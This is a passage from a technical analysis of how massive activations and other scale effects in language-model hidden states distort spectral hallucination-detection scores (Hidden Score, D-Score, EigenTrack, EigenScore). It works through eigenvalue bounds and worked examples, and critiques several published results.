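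The proportions change if every vector in the set contains the massive value, as the first tokens of 100 different texts do in LLaMA2-7B. The value has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so the squared mean is 6.5 million and the variance is about 20,000. Centring therefore removes more than 99% of the total. But the remaining variance is still tens of thousands of times larger than that of an ordinary coordinate in that model, which is well below 1.

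## Effect on scores computed over the tokens of one response

A score that puts every token of a text into one matrix usually includes the first token, which has a massive activation in most current models. The effect of this activation depends on how the score summarizes the eigenvalues. The activation pushes matrix entropy close to zero, but it raises the mean log eigenvalue only a little, by an amount that shrinks as the text gets longer. In scores that compare each eigenvalue with the largest one, the activation determines the largest eigenvalue and therefore affects every comparison.

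### One long vector forces a dominant eigenvalue

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* contains a theorem about texts in which one token's vector, $x_0$, is much longer than the others. (A vector's length is called its norm below, to keep it apart from the length of a text.) Let $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$, and let $R$ be the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_0$ and another token $x_i$, the quantity

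$$\rho = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

measures alignment. It is 0 if all the other tokens are perpendicular to $x_0$ and 1 if they are all parallel to it. The theorem gives a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of the uncentred Gram matrix:

$$\lambda_1 \geq M + \rho R$$

The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of $\sum_i (x_i \cdot v)^2$ over all unit vectors $v$. When $v$ points along $x_0$, the long token contributes $M$ to this sum and the other tokens together contribute $\rho R$, so the largest eigenvalue is at least $M + \rho R$.

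The eigenvalues add up to $M + R$, so the largest one's share of the total is at least

$$p = \frac{M + \rho R}{M + R}$$

The paper calls this share "anisotropy", but a high share does not imply a high average cosine similarity. One vector much longer than the others can push the share close to 1 even if all the token vectors are perpendicular to each other.

A high share leaves little room for entropy. With $r$ nonzero eigenvalues, and provided $p$ is at least $1/r$, matrix entropy can't exceed

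$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

The first two terms are the entropy of the split between the largest eigenvalue and the rest. The last term is the most the remaining eigenvalues can add, when they are all equal. The whole expression goes to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

These bounds are nearly exact in the layers that have massive activations. In the paper's averages over 100 texts for Pythia 410M, the largest singular value in layers 5 to 15 was almost equal to the norm of the beginning-of-text marker, and the measured entropy was almost equal to its upper limit. The limit was loose in earlier layers, before the massive activation forms. In the middle layers of both Pythia 410M and LLaMA3 8B, leaving out $\rho$ barely weakened the bounds, so nearly all of the effect comes from the norm of a single token.

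The same thing happens in larger models and on different kinds of text. In six models processing 7,500 school maths problems, entropy fell at the layers where the marker's norm jumped. The layer-to-layer changes in entropy and norm had an average correlation of −0.9. Code, web text and harder maths problems gave similar curves, and in Pythia 410M the change came at layer 5 for every input.

An intervention on LLaMA3 8B shows that the massive activation causes the drop in entropy. The marker's norm is normally about a hundred times larger than that of the other tokens, but deleting the first feed-forward block's contribution to the marker kept it within twice theirs. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 of its maximum in the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and only blocking every stage fully restored entropy.

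Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, found the same collapse in a 2-billion-parameter model they trained, with normalized entropy close to zero in the middle layers. They did not measure massive activations, so their result doesn't show that these cause the collapse. A second model with narrower middle layers kept higher entropy there and predicted text slightly better, so good prediction doesn't require the collapse.

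### What happens in a text of 100 tokens

An idealized example shows how differently the two summaries behave. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular. The first has a norm of 2,970, which is about what the average massive values in LLaMA2-7B produce. The other 99 have a norm of 30, a round number chosen for illustration. Then $\rho$ is 0, $M$ is 8,820,900 and $R$ is 89,100, so the first token accounts for 99% of the total squared norm.

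Matrix entropy is then 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is 2% of the maximum of 4.61 it would reach if all 100 tokens had a norm of 30. This is about the level measured in LLaMA3 8B. The mean log eigenvalue rises by only 0.09, because the first token changes one of the 100 logarithms averaged. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer texts.

| Tokens | Entropy, all norms 30 | Entropy, first norm 2,970 | Mean log eigenvalue, all norms 30 | Mean log eigenvalue, first norm 2,970 |
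|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.009 | 6.80 | 7.72 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.10 | 6.80 | 6.89 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.95 | 6.80 | 6.81 |

These figures are arithmetic, not measurements, and none of the detection papers has checked them against labelled hallucinations.

A massive activation does harm by changing what determines the order of the scores; low entropy alone would be harmless. Suppose the ordinary tokens of one text spread over half as many directions as those of another, a difference the score should detect. Without a massive activation, halving the directions lowers the entropy by 0.69, while ten extra tokens raise it by 0.10. With the massive activation, halving the directions lowers the entropy by only 0.007, while ten extra tokens raise it by 0.010. A 5% increase in the norm of the ordinary tokens, with the first token unchanged, also has a larger effect than the halving, raising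 the entropy by 0.009. In this regime, matrix entropy mostly measures the total weight of the ordinary tokens relative to the first token.

The mean log eigenvalue holds up much better. It also doesn't need the assumption that tokens are perpendicular, because a determinant splits exactly. Adding a vector to a set multiplies the volume by the vector's height above the space that the others span. If $h_0$ is this height for the first token, and $G_{\text{rest}}$ is the Gram matrix of the other tokens, then

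$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det G = \frac{1}{m}\log\det G_{\text{rest}} + \frac{2}{m}\log h_0$$

The massive activation therefore adds a separate term without changing the contribution of the other tokens. In the example, the first token adds $9.19/m$ more than an ordinary token would. The massive activation typically varies by 5.5%, which changes the score of a 100-token text by about 0.001.

The score still depends on the number of tokens. Sriramanan and colleagues divide the log-determinant by $m$ to remove the explicit dependence on input length, but the division also makes the first token's share larger in short texts. The extra term from the first token differs by 0.46 between a text of 10 tokens and one of 20, as much as if the norm of every ordinary token in the shorter text were about a quarter larger. Between 300 and 320 tokens, the difference is 0.002. The effect is probably negligible on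 long passages, but it could reorder the scores of short answers to short questions. Whether that would help or hurt the AUROC depends on whether the wrong answers in a dataset tend to be shorter or longer than the right ones.

This dependence on length may have contributed to what Yeats and colleagues found when they repeated multiplication answers or cut them short, but their experiments don't separate it from the effect of near-copied tokens. Their perturbation normalization compares a response with altered copies of itself. This should cancel most of the length term because the copies have nearly the same number of tokens.

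The best-performing layers give little evidence about whether the massive activation hides the signal from matrix entropy. For wrong multiplication results, matrix entropy worked best at layer 30 of 32 (counting from 0), where massive activations have often begun to shrink. We would expect this if the massive activation hides the signal in earlier layers, but Hidden Score, which should be affected much less, also worked best at layer 30.

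### Why a second massive token adds little volume

Some models have a second massive token, often the first full stop or newline. The theorem covers only one massive token, but its argument extends to $n$ of them. The matrix is then close to a matrix of rank at most $n$, so entropy stays low.

The volume depends on the angle between the massive tokens. If the second is nearly parallel to the first, it has a large norm but little height, meaning the component perpendicular to the first. In the LLaMA2-7B sentence from Sun, Chen and colleagues, if one token has the values 2,622 and 1,547 and the other has 802 and 477, with matching signs, the second token's massive values have a combined norm of 933, but their component perpendicular to the first token's is only about 3.3. The second token's height then comes almost entirely from its ordinary coordinates, so the token adds about as much volume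 as any other.

If the 100-token example includes such a pair, with the second token equal to the first plus a perpendicular part of norm 30, the mean log eigenvalue stays at 6.89, the same as with one massive token, while entropy falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If the second token had the same norm as the first but were perpendicular to it, the mean log eigenvalue would rise to 6.99 and entropy to 0.74.

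The second token leaves the volume unchanged only if its cosine similarity to the first is very close to 1. At 0.99, a token with a norm of 2,970 has a component of 419 perpendicular to the first, and would add 0.05 to the mean log eigenvalue of the 100-token text. A plot that shows two tokens pointing in almost the same direction is therefore not precise enough to show that the second leaves the volume unchanged.

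A second massive token changes matrix entropy even if it is exactly parallel to the first. If a full stop in the answer becomes massive and roughly halves the entropy, the score could separate answers by punctuation. This can't happen if the prompt already contains the full stop or newline that becomes massive, because every text then has its second massive token in the prompt.

### Which tokens Hidden Score includes

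Whether this affects Hidden Score depends on which tokens go into the matrix, whether the program centres it, and whether it adds a ridge term. Sriramanan and colleagues define the score over both the prompt and the response, without centring or a ridge term. The prompt includes any system prompt (the standing instructions a chat program places before the user's question), so the first token of the whole input is always in the matrix and contributes in full.

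Small departures from the definition can change the result. For example, a program might keep only the columns of $H$ that belong to the response, which would exclude the first token of the sequence. The remaining hidden states would not change, because the model would still have read the prompt. In models such as LLaMA2-13B, which have massive activations only at the first token, this would remove all of them. In LLaMA2-7B, a token with massive activations would remain only if the first full stop or newline came in the response.

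Centring would remove little of the massive activations. EigenScore subtracts each vector's own average from its coordinates, but average massive values of 2,557 and −1,507 would shift that average by only 0.26 in a vector with 4,096 coordinates. Subtracting the average token vector would also leave nearly all of the massive activation in a text of 100 tokens.

A ridge term of 0.001 is negligible next to eigenvalues of 900 or 8.8 million, and matters only for directions in which the tokens barely differ, such as those from near-repetitions. The choice of tokens is therefore the most important of the three. Anyone comparing published Hidden Scores or running the released code should first check whether the matrix starts at the prompt or at the response.

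### Numerical overflow

Massive activations can also make the calculation overflow. Many programs run language models in half precision, a 16-bit number format whose largest finite value is 65,504. A coordinate of 2,600 fits in this format, but its square, 6.76 million, is too large, as is the square of any value above about 256. If a program multiplies $H^\top$ by $H$ and stores the result in half precision, the first token's diagonal entry becomes infinite, and the eigenvalue routine fails or returns meaningless numbers. This happens even if the hardware sums the products at higher precision, because the overflow occurs when the program stores the result.

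The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, so it doesn't overflow here, but it is less precise. Near 8.8 million, consecutive bfloat16 numbers are 65,536 apart, so adding 900 from an ordinary token leaves the number unchanged.

Converting the hidden states to 32-bit numbers before multiplying prevents the overflow, but small eigenvalues can still be inaccurate. Rounding errors in an eigenvalue routine are typically proportional to the largest eigenvalue. With 32-bit numbers and a largest eigenvalue of 8.8 million, the errors are around 1, which is much larger than a ridge term of 0.001 or any true eigenvalue much below 1. The mean logarithm is sensitive to these small eigenvalues. Using 64-bit numbers avoids the problem, as does computing the singular values of $H$ directly instead of forming the Gram matrix.

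### D-Score

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, propose counting directions instead of averaging logarithms. They run one text through a model, collect the token hidden states at one layer as the columns of an uncentred matrix, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ The score is the number of singular values that are not too far below the largest:

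$$D_\tau = \#\left\{ i : \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \leq \tau \right\}, \qquad \tau > 1$$

With $\tau = 10$, for instance, the count includes every singular value that is at least a tenth of the largest. A higher count means the text is more suspect. The calculation can stop at the first singular value below the cutoff, which saves time when only a few reach it.

The count is based on the idea that a supported text produces a coherent set of hidden states concentrated in a few directions, while a false claim that conflicts with the model's knowledge adds traces of doubt or counter-evidence in new directions. Raimondi and colleagues prove a simple version of this. They write the hidden states as the sum of a coherent part $S$ and a conflict part $C$. The directions of $C$ are perpendicular to those of $S$, and its largest singular value is at most $\sigma_1(S)$, the largest singular value of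 $S$. If $q$ singular values of $C$ reach $\sigma_1(S)/\tau$, the score rises by at least $q$. They call the perpendicularity assumption idealized. They also restrict the method to errors that the model can in some sense recognize, since a false claim can't conflict with knowledge the model lacks.

The experiments use FAVA-Annotation and the summarization part of RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked claims that the source document does not support. The table compares D-Score with Hidden Score by AUROC and by the share of hallucinated texts that each detects at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

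| Dataset and model | Hidden Score AUROC | D-Score AUROC | Hidden Score, caught | D-Score, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| FAVA, Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.541 | 0.573 | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.550 | 0.615 | 15.8% | 12.9% |
| RAGTruth, Vicuna-7B | 0.519 | 0.602 | 12.5% | 13.7% |

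D-Score has the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. Hidden Score detects more hallucinations on RAGTruth with Llama-3-8B, however, although Raimondi and colleagues write that D-Score improves every metric on that dataset.

The lead is less secure than it looks in the table. The FAVA percentages are all consistent with 167 hallucinated texts and 167 others. With so few texts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 3 points. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, Hidden Score's detection rate corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 221, and D-Score's to a whole number out of 241, so the two methods were probably not scored on the same texts. Perplexity and two other simple baselines each have the same FAVA AUROC, to four digits, for Llama-2-7B as for Llama-3-8B. This is unlikely to be chance and looks like a copying error.

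Selection also favours D-Score because it has two settings to tune, the layer and $\tau$, while Hidden Score has only the layer. The results are for each model's best-performing layer, and choosing that layer on the test data inflates the AUROC. Raimondi and colleagues recommend fixing both settings on separate calibration data in practice, but they don't report results obtained that way. They also don't state which $\tau$ produced the main results.

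An appendix includes a heat map of AUROC by layer and $\tau$ for Llama-3-8B on FAVA. Many neighbouring combinations perform about equally well, so the good results are less likely to depend on a single lucky setting. The heat map covers only this model and dataset, so it does not show whether settings chosen on one dataset work on another.

Raimondi and colleagues also tested D-Score on subsets of FAVA where the model's judgment matched the human annotators'. If D-Score responds to conflict with the model's knowledge, it should perform better on these subsets. When they kept only the hallucinated texts that the model had flagged, the AUROC for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.670 to 0.725, on 118 samples. It stayed at about 0.63 for Llama-2-7B and rose by 1.5 points for Vicuna-7B. These results give modest support to their explanation, and most of that support comes from Llama-3-8B.

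### When a massive activation sets the largest singular value

D-Score is defined over all the input tokens, so in a layer with massive activations $\sigma_1$ is almost exactly the norm of the first token. That norm barely changes between texts, so the cutoff $\sigma_1/\tau$, which was designed to be relative, is in effect an absolute threshold. With a first-token norm of 2,970 and a $\tau$ of 10, it is always about 297.

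This makes D-Score depend on the magnitude of the hidden states. Raimondi and colleagues present it as measuring shape instead of magnitude, because it doesn't change if every hidden state doubles in size. But if the ordinary tokens' hidden states grow while the first token's stays fixed, their singular values rise while the cutoff stays the same, so more of them pass it.

It also becomes hard for any direction to pass. The ordinary directions share a total of at most $R$, and each one that counts needs at least $M/\tau^2$, so

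$$D_\tau \leq 1 + \tau^2 \frac{R}{M}$$

With a $\tau$ of 10, the score can be at most 2 for the 100-token example and at most 11 for 1,000 tokens. This limit rises with the number of tokens even if the text becomes no more varied. To count toward the score, the conflict that the theory relies on would need a singular value of at least 297, about ten times the norm of an ordinary token, so it would have to extend over roughly a hundred tokens in the same direction. A larger $\tau$ lowers this cutoff. At a $\tau$ of 100, for example, it is 29.7, and a single token could be enough.

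These conclusions follow from the definition and the theorem, but no published experiment tests them. They apply fully only if the best layers have massive activations, and the results tables don't list which layers those are. Near the end of the network, where massive activations shrink, $\sigma_1$ may come from the direction that ordinary tokens share. The cutoff would then vary with how similar the tokens are.

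If the first token sets the cutoff, D-Score's advantage over Hidden Score could come partly from text length. Recomputing the score without the first token and measuring the AUROC of the token count alone would help test this. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length can influence the score and suggest calibrating it separately for texts of different lengths. They list centred and normalized matrices as future work.

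### EigenTrack's leading eigenvalues

*EigenTrack* applies similar statistics to a moving window. At each generated token, it joins the activations from several layers into one vector and stacks the vectors of the last $N$ tokens into a matrix. It then computes 22 features from the eigenvalues of the matrix's uncentred covariance, including the leading eigenvalues, the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ and the entropy. A trained recurrent network processes these features step by step. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

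Other features measure how far the eigenvalues are from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues that noise would produce. If every entry is independent noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the nonzero eigenvalues of a large matrix lie between $s^2(1-\sqrt{q})^2$ and $s^2(1+\sqrt{q})^2$, where $q$ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of tokens. Eigenvalues above this range indicate structure. The paper hypothesizes that factual text has more such structure and that hallucination moves the eigenvalues closer to those of noise.

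The paper justifies the comparison by arguing that LayerNorm gives activations a mean close to zero. This argument fails for an uncentred matrix because LayerNorm subtracts the average over one token's coordinates, whereas the noise law requires each coordinate to average zero over tokens. RMSNorm, which LLaMA models use instead, doesn't subtract a mean. A direction shared by the tokens in a window can therefore push the largest eigenvalue above the noise range for both true and false texts.

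The windows follow the generated tokens, so they normally exclude the first token of the prompt and its massive activations. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, however, a full stop or newline in the response could still have massive activations if the prompt contained neither. If that token has norm 933, as in the sentence above, and is in a single-layer window with 49 ordinary tokens of norm 30, the largest eigenvalue is at least 17,400. In a window of only ordinary tokens, it can't exceed 900. The eigenvalue would jump when the token entered the window and drop back 50 steps later, so the leading-eigenvalue features would reflect the position of the full stop or newline.

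Concatenating vectors from several layers adds a further imbalance. The Gram matrix of the concatenated vectors is the sum of the layers' Gram matrices, so layers with large norms dominate. The effect of massive activations also depends on where the program reads activations. According to the paper's overview, it reads them in the feed-forward layers, whose outputs contain massive values mainly where the network writes or cancels them.

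EigenTrack's classifier can learn to ignore such jumps, or to use them if they correlate with the labels. Leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance from the noise law were consistently among the most useful features. On LLaMa-7B, the best set of three features reached an AUROC of 0.79 and the worst 0.70, compared with 0.89 for all 22. The paper doesn't test removing massive tokens or centring the window, so it's unclear how much the performance depends on either.

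One of its plots suggests that the magnitude of the hidden states contributes. For LLaMa-3B, hallucinated texts had larger leading and median eigenvalues. The paper interprets the larger leading eigenvalues as concentration in a few directions, but the same texts had higher entropy, which means less concentration. Larger hidden states would explain why both the leading and median eigenvalues rose, but the entropy must have risen for another reason, since it does not depend on overall size.

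The labels raise another doubt, because a detector could succeed by detecting that the question doesn't fit the passage. For each passage in the dataset, the model answered either the matching question or an unrelated one written by another model. Answers to matching questions were labeled factual and answers to unrelated ones hallucinated, and a larger model checked the answers. Covariance scores are sensitive to this kind of mismatch. In tests by Yeats and colleagues, Hidden Score detected responses to the wrong question with an AUROC of 0.94 across three subjects, but it reached only 0.57 for badly wrong answers to the right question.

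## Effect on scores computed over several sampled answers

EigenScore takes one hidden state per answer, from the answer's last token, so its matrix never includes the massive activation at the first token of the input. The ten hidden states share a large common direction, which the formula doesn't remove, but this direction has little effect on the score. The number of differently worded answers has a much larger effect because of the ridge term. Massive activations can still distort the score if some of the ten answers end on a token that has one and the others don't.

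### The centring matrix keeps the shared direction

In EigenScore's formula, $\Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z$, the matrix $J_d$ averages each embedding's own $d$ coordinates and subtracts that number from all of them. Each entry of the 10 by 10 matrix is therefore

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (z_{ik} - \bar z_i)(z_{jk} - \bar z_j)$$

where $z_{ik}$ is coordinate $k$ of answer $i$'s embedding and $\bar z_i$ is the average of that embedding's coordinates. An ordinary covariance matrix would subtract the average embedding of the ten answers instead. The formula is not a misprint. Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, restate EigenScore with the same matrix, and LM-Polygraph's code builds it the same way.

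For the vectors $a = (2,1,0)$ and $b = (2,0,1)$, ordinary centring removes the large eigenvalue of 9. $J_d$ instead subtracts 1 from every coordinate, which gives $(1,0,-1)$ and $(1,-1,0)$, with eigenvalues 3 and 1. The larger eigenvalue still comes from the part the vectors share, and it fell as far as 3 only because the example has three coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, $J_d$ still removes only one direction, and usually leaves nearly everything that the answers have in common.

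A vector $\mu$ shared by all $K$ embeddings contributes about $K \lVert J_d\,\mu \rVert^2$ to the largest eigenvalue. This contribution can be large. In the examples in Chen and colleagues' appendix where the answers have more than one wording, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 54% to 97% of the sum of all the eigenvalues.

### Reproducing the published scores

The examples are questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search-engine queries, with ten answers each from LLaMA-7B. When all ten answers to the Stanley Cup question were "the detroit red wings", the eigenvalues were 5.235 and nine values of 0.001, which is the ridge term alone. With base-10 logarithms, this gives the printed score:

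$$\frac{\log_{10} 5.235 + 9\log_{10} 0.001}{10} = \frac{0.72 - 27}{10} = -2.63$$

Natural logarithms would give −6.05.

Another question is where the body best absorbs iron. The answers include "in the liver", "small intestine", "fat" and four other wordings. The eigenvalues are 3.716, 0.434, 0.378, 0.175, 0.099, 0.042, 0.025 and three values of 0.001. The logarithms of the first seven add up to −4.95 and those of the last three to −9. The score is the mean of all ten, −1.40, which again matches the printed value. The same calculation reproduces the other scores to within 0.01.

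| Question | Different wordings | Largest eigenvalue | Second largest | EigenScore | Model's answer labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Stanley Cups | 1 | 5.24 | 0.001 | −2.63 | Wrong |
| Good that replaces another good | 2 | 5.11 | 0.18 | −2.40 | Correct |
| Whom the US won independence from | 3 | 4.47 | 0.28 | −2.23 | Correct |
| Who said "no sense of decency" | 5 | 3.63 | 0.81 | −1.85 | Correct |
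| Largest area of the motor cortex | 5 | 3.76 | 0.62 | −1.69 | Wrong |
| Who said "not go quietly" | 6 | 3.33 | 0.59 | −1.61 | Wrong |
| End of the Latin mass | 6 | 3.80 | 0.48 | −1.59 | Wrong |
| Second Alchemyst book | 6 | 2.09 | 0.70 | −1.41 | Wrong |
| Where the body absorbs iron | 7 | 3.72 | 0.43 | −1.40 | Wrong |
| Ends of the Highway of Heroes | 9 | 3.32 | 0.40 | −1.05 | Wrong |

Chen and colleagues classify an answer as hallucinated if its score is above −1.74, a threshold they chose to balance the two kinds of error. Among these ten questions, none with fewer wordings scores higher than one with more. The examples are hand-picked, so this pattern is weak evidence by itself, but the formula explains why scores should closely follow the number of wordings.

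### Why the score partly counts wordings

A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so two sampled answers with the same tokens have identical last hidden states, and the second adds no new direction to the matrix. In every example above, the number of eigenvalues greater than 0.001 equals the number of different wordings.

Suppose the $K$ answers have $c$ different wordings, which occur $n_1, \dots, n_c$ times, and let $G$ be the $c$ by $c$ matrix $\Sigma$ for one copy of each. The nonzero eigenvalues of the full matrix are those of $G$ multiplied by a diagonal matrix of the counts, so their product is $\det G$ times the product of the counts. As long as they are all well above $\alpha$, this leads to

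$$\text{EigenScore} \approx \frac{1}{K}\Big[(K-c)\log\alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{c}\log n_i + \log\det G\Big]$$

The first term depends only on the number of wordings. With ten answers and a ridge term of 0.001, every repeated answer contributes −0.3. A new wording replaces that contribution with one based on the logarithm of an eigenvalue, which is typically between 0.03 and 0.8 in the examples, and this raises the score by about 0.2. The score is 1.58 higher for the question with nine wordings than for the question with one, or 0.20 per additional wording.

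How often each wording occurs has much less effect. If nine answers agree and one differs, the counts contribute $\log_{10}(9 \times 1)/10 = 0.095$ to the score, while a five–five split contributes 0.140. The score is therefore nearly the same for one odd answer as for an even split, although these suggest quite different levels of uncertainty.

The last term measures how different the wordings are, so EigenScore can partly discount trivial variation. The answers to the "not go quietly" question include "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy". The smallest eigenvalue above the floor is 0.005, probably from this pair, and it raises the score by 0.07 instead of the usual 0.2. For the Highway of Heroes, two answers differ only in capitalization, and the smallest eigenvalue above the floor is 0.010. But the eigenvalue of 0.18 that separates "a substitute" from "substitute" raises the score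 by 0.22, as much as a real disagreement might.

A count of distinct strings would be an informative baseline for EigenScore. The main tables from Chen and colleagues omit this count but include lexical similarity, the average word overlap between pairs of answers. With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore with clipping beat lexical similarity in AUROC by 5.6 points on CoQA and 6.6 on SQuAD, where answers are relatively long, by 2.7 on Natural Questions, and by 0.1 on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words. The hidden states seem to add little information beyond the wording when answers are this short. With long answers, all ten usually differ, so the count is the same for every question and only the geometric part of the score can distinguish the questions.

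The effect of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also fits this account. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a related score on Mistral-7B and reports average AUROCs of 0.677 at temperature 0.1, 0.777 at both 0.5 and 1.0, and 0.644 at 2.0, each for the best of four layer choices. At very low temperatures most questions get ten identical answers, and at very high ones almost every answer is different, so the number of distinct answers no longer separates questions. However, the decline at the extremes does not prove that the score counts distinct answers, because the answers themselves also carry less information about uncertainty there.

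### How little the largest eigenvalue matters

Doubling the largest eigenvalue raises EigenScore by $\log_{10}(2)/10 = 0.03$. Across the ten examples, the largest eigenvalue ranges from 2.09 to 5.24, which changes the score by at most 0.04, while the scores differ by up to 1.58. Strong anisotropy in the answer embeddings therefore has little effect on EigenScore, even though it dominates the matrix.

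An outlier dimension or massive activation that all ten answers share is also mostly harmless. Suppose all ten answers to the Stanley Cup question ended on a token with massive values of combined norm 2,970, as in LLaMA2-7B. The largest eigenvalue, on the scale of the published ones, would rise from 5.2 to about 21,500, and the score would rise by 0.36. If this happened for every question, all scores would rise together. The typical 5.5% variation in the massive value would change a score by only 0.005.

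The exception is a group of questions that each received ten identical answers. Their scores have the same nine floor terms and differ only in the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is ten times the variance of one embedding's coordinates, plus the ridge term, so it reflects the embedding's length. The wrong Stanley Cup answer and a repeated correct one both score −2.63, so their ranking depends on differences in the third decimal place. On a dataset of short answers, such groups could be large, and an outlier dimension that varies with the last token could reorder the questions within them, though there is little reason to expect their order to be informative even without it.

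### The scale of the embeddings

The published eigenvalues seem too small for the formula as written. Ten copies of one embedding $z$ give a largest eigenvalue of $10\lVert J_d z\rVert^2$ plus the ridge term, so the published value of 5.235 implies that $J_d z$ has a length of 0.72. Its coordinates would then be around 0.01, far below the median magnitude of 0.2 in LLaMA2-7B, a close relative of the model used here. Chen and colleagues probably used a standard covariance routine, which divides by the number of observations minus one. That divisor is 4,095 here because $J_d$ treats the coordinates as the observations. Dividing by it implies a length of 46 and a coordinate standard deviation of 0.72, which is much more plausible.

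LM-Polygraph applies the formula literally, without the division, and keeps $\alpha$ at 0.001. This changes more than the units. If a program multiplies $\Sigma$ by a factor $s$, every eigenvalue well above the floor gains $\log s$, but the repeated answers stay at $\log\alpha$. The score rises by approximately

$$\frac{c}{K}\log s$$

which is proportional to the number of wordings. For $s = 4{,}095$ and base-10 logarithms, each wording adds another 0.36 to the score. Wordings now outweigh the differences between them, and trivial variants count for more. In base-10 units, the eigenvalue that probably comes from the full stop in "robert f. kennedy" would raise the score by 0.42, compared with 0.59 for the one that separates "a substitute" from "substitute". On the published scale, the figures are 0.07 and 0.22.

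The opposite problem arises if the eigenvalues are much smaller than $\alpha$. In that case, with natural logarithms,

$$\log(\lambda + \alpha) \approx \log\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

and the score depends mainly on the sum of the eigenvalues. That sum is the total squared length of the embeddings after $J_d$, and it doesn't depend on whether the answers agree. A program that scaled each embedding to length 1 and then divided by 4,095 would come close to this, because all ten eigenvalues together would add up to at most 0.0024.

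The effect of a given $\alpha$ therefore depends on the length of the hidden states in each model or layer. If one model's hidden states are ten times longer than another's, each wording adds an extra 0.2, about twice the usual amount. Setting $\alpha$ to a fixed fraction of a typical squared embedding length, measured on separate text, would avoid this.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses base-10 logarithms, a covariance matrix and the same $\alpha$. But it averages the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer and reads the last layer by default, whereas Chen and colleagues recommend the last token and the middle layer. Results labelled "EigenScore" can therefore come from three different calculations.

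### One answer that ends on a massive activation

The harmful case is a large coordinate that appears in some answers but not in others. Let $B$ be the matrix $\Sigma + \alpha I$ without this coordinate, on the published scale, and let the vector $t$ list the coordinate's value in each answer, divided by $\sqrt{4{,}095}$. Apart from a tiny correction from $J_d$, the coordinate adds $tt^\top$ to the matrix. A standard identity for determinants then gives the change in the score:

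$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\log\big(1 + t^\top B^{-1} t\big)$$

If the coordinate is nonzero only for answer $j$, where its value is $t_j$, this becomes $\frac{1}{K}\log(1 + t_j^2/h_j^2)$, where $h_j^2 = 1/(B^{-1})_{jj}$. Without the ridge term, $h_j$ would be the distance from answer $j$'s embedding to the space that the others span. If all ten answers are otherwise identical, $h_j^2$ is 0.0011, just above the ridge term. The table compares this case with an answer that already differs from the rest, for which it uses $h_j^2 = 0.2$, a middling eigenvalue in the published examples.

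| Value of the coordinate in one answer | Rise in score, otherwise identical answers | Rise in score, answer already different |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (outlier dimension) | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2,970 (massive activation) | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Because the score uses a logarithm, a massive activation moves it by only 0.4 to 0.5 more than an outlier dimension of 10 does, even though its squared value is about 88,000 times as large. Still, a rise of 0.63 is equivalent to about three extra wordings. For example, the answers to the question about US independence are "britain", "england" and "great britain", and the score is −2.23. If one of the repeated answers ended on a full stop with a massive activation, the score would rise to about −1.6, above the threshold of −1.74, and a correct answer would be classified as hallucinated.

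Further answers that end on a massive token have little additional effect, because massive tokens point in nearly the same direction. The score shifts when the ten answers mix massive and ordinary endings. If the answers are otherwise identical, nine massive endings and one ordinary one give the same score, about −2.00, as one massive ending and nine ordinary ones. If each answer has a 10% chance of ending on a massive token, 65% of questions will have at least one such answer. The score therefore shifts by roughly half a point for some questions and not others, depending on punctuation. Sampling 20 answers halves the shift but makes a mixture more likely.

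Whether a mixture can occur depends on which tokens are massive in the model. It can't occur in LLaMA2-13B, GPT-2 or MPT, where only the first input token is massive. It is unlikely in LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop or newline is also massive, because most prompts already contain one. It is more likely in the models with massive delimiters (Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B). In LLaMA2-70B, massive numerals could also affect unpunctuated answers to "when" questions.

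The scores also depend on which token the code selects as the last one. If it includes the newline or end marker that stops generation, all completed answers end on the same kind of token, and only answers cut off at the length limit differ. *OpenHalDet* averages over tokens, which includes a token with a massive activation from anywhere in the answer but divides its value by the number of tokens. In a ten-token answer that already differs from the others, the score would rise by about 0.20 instead of 0.40. By the last layer, most massive activations have shrunk.

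Nobody has measured how often mixed endings occur, but the available evidence suggests that they are uncommon in short-answer tests. Only one of the ten answers to the Latin mass question, a full sentence, ends with a full stop. A massive final token would have produced an eigenvalue of around 2,000, but the largest is 3.80. Chen and colleagues' clipping would not have hidden such a large eigenvalue, because it acts on a later layer than the one that supplies the embeddings.

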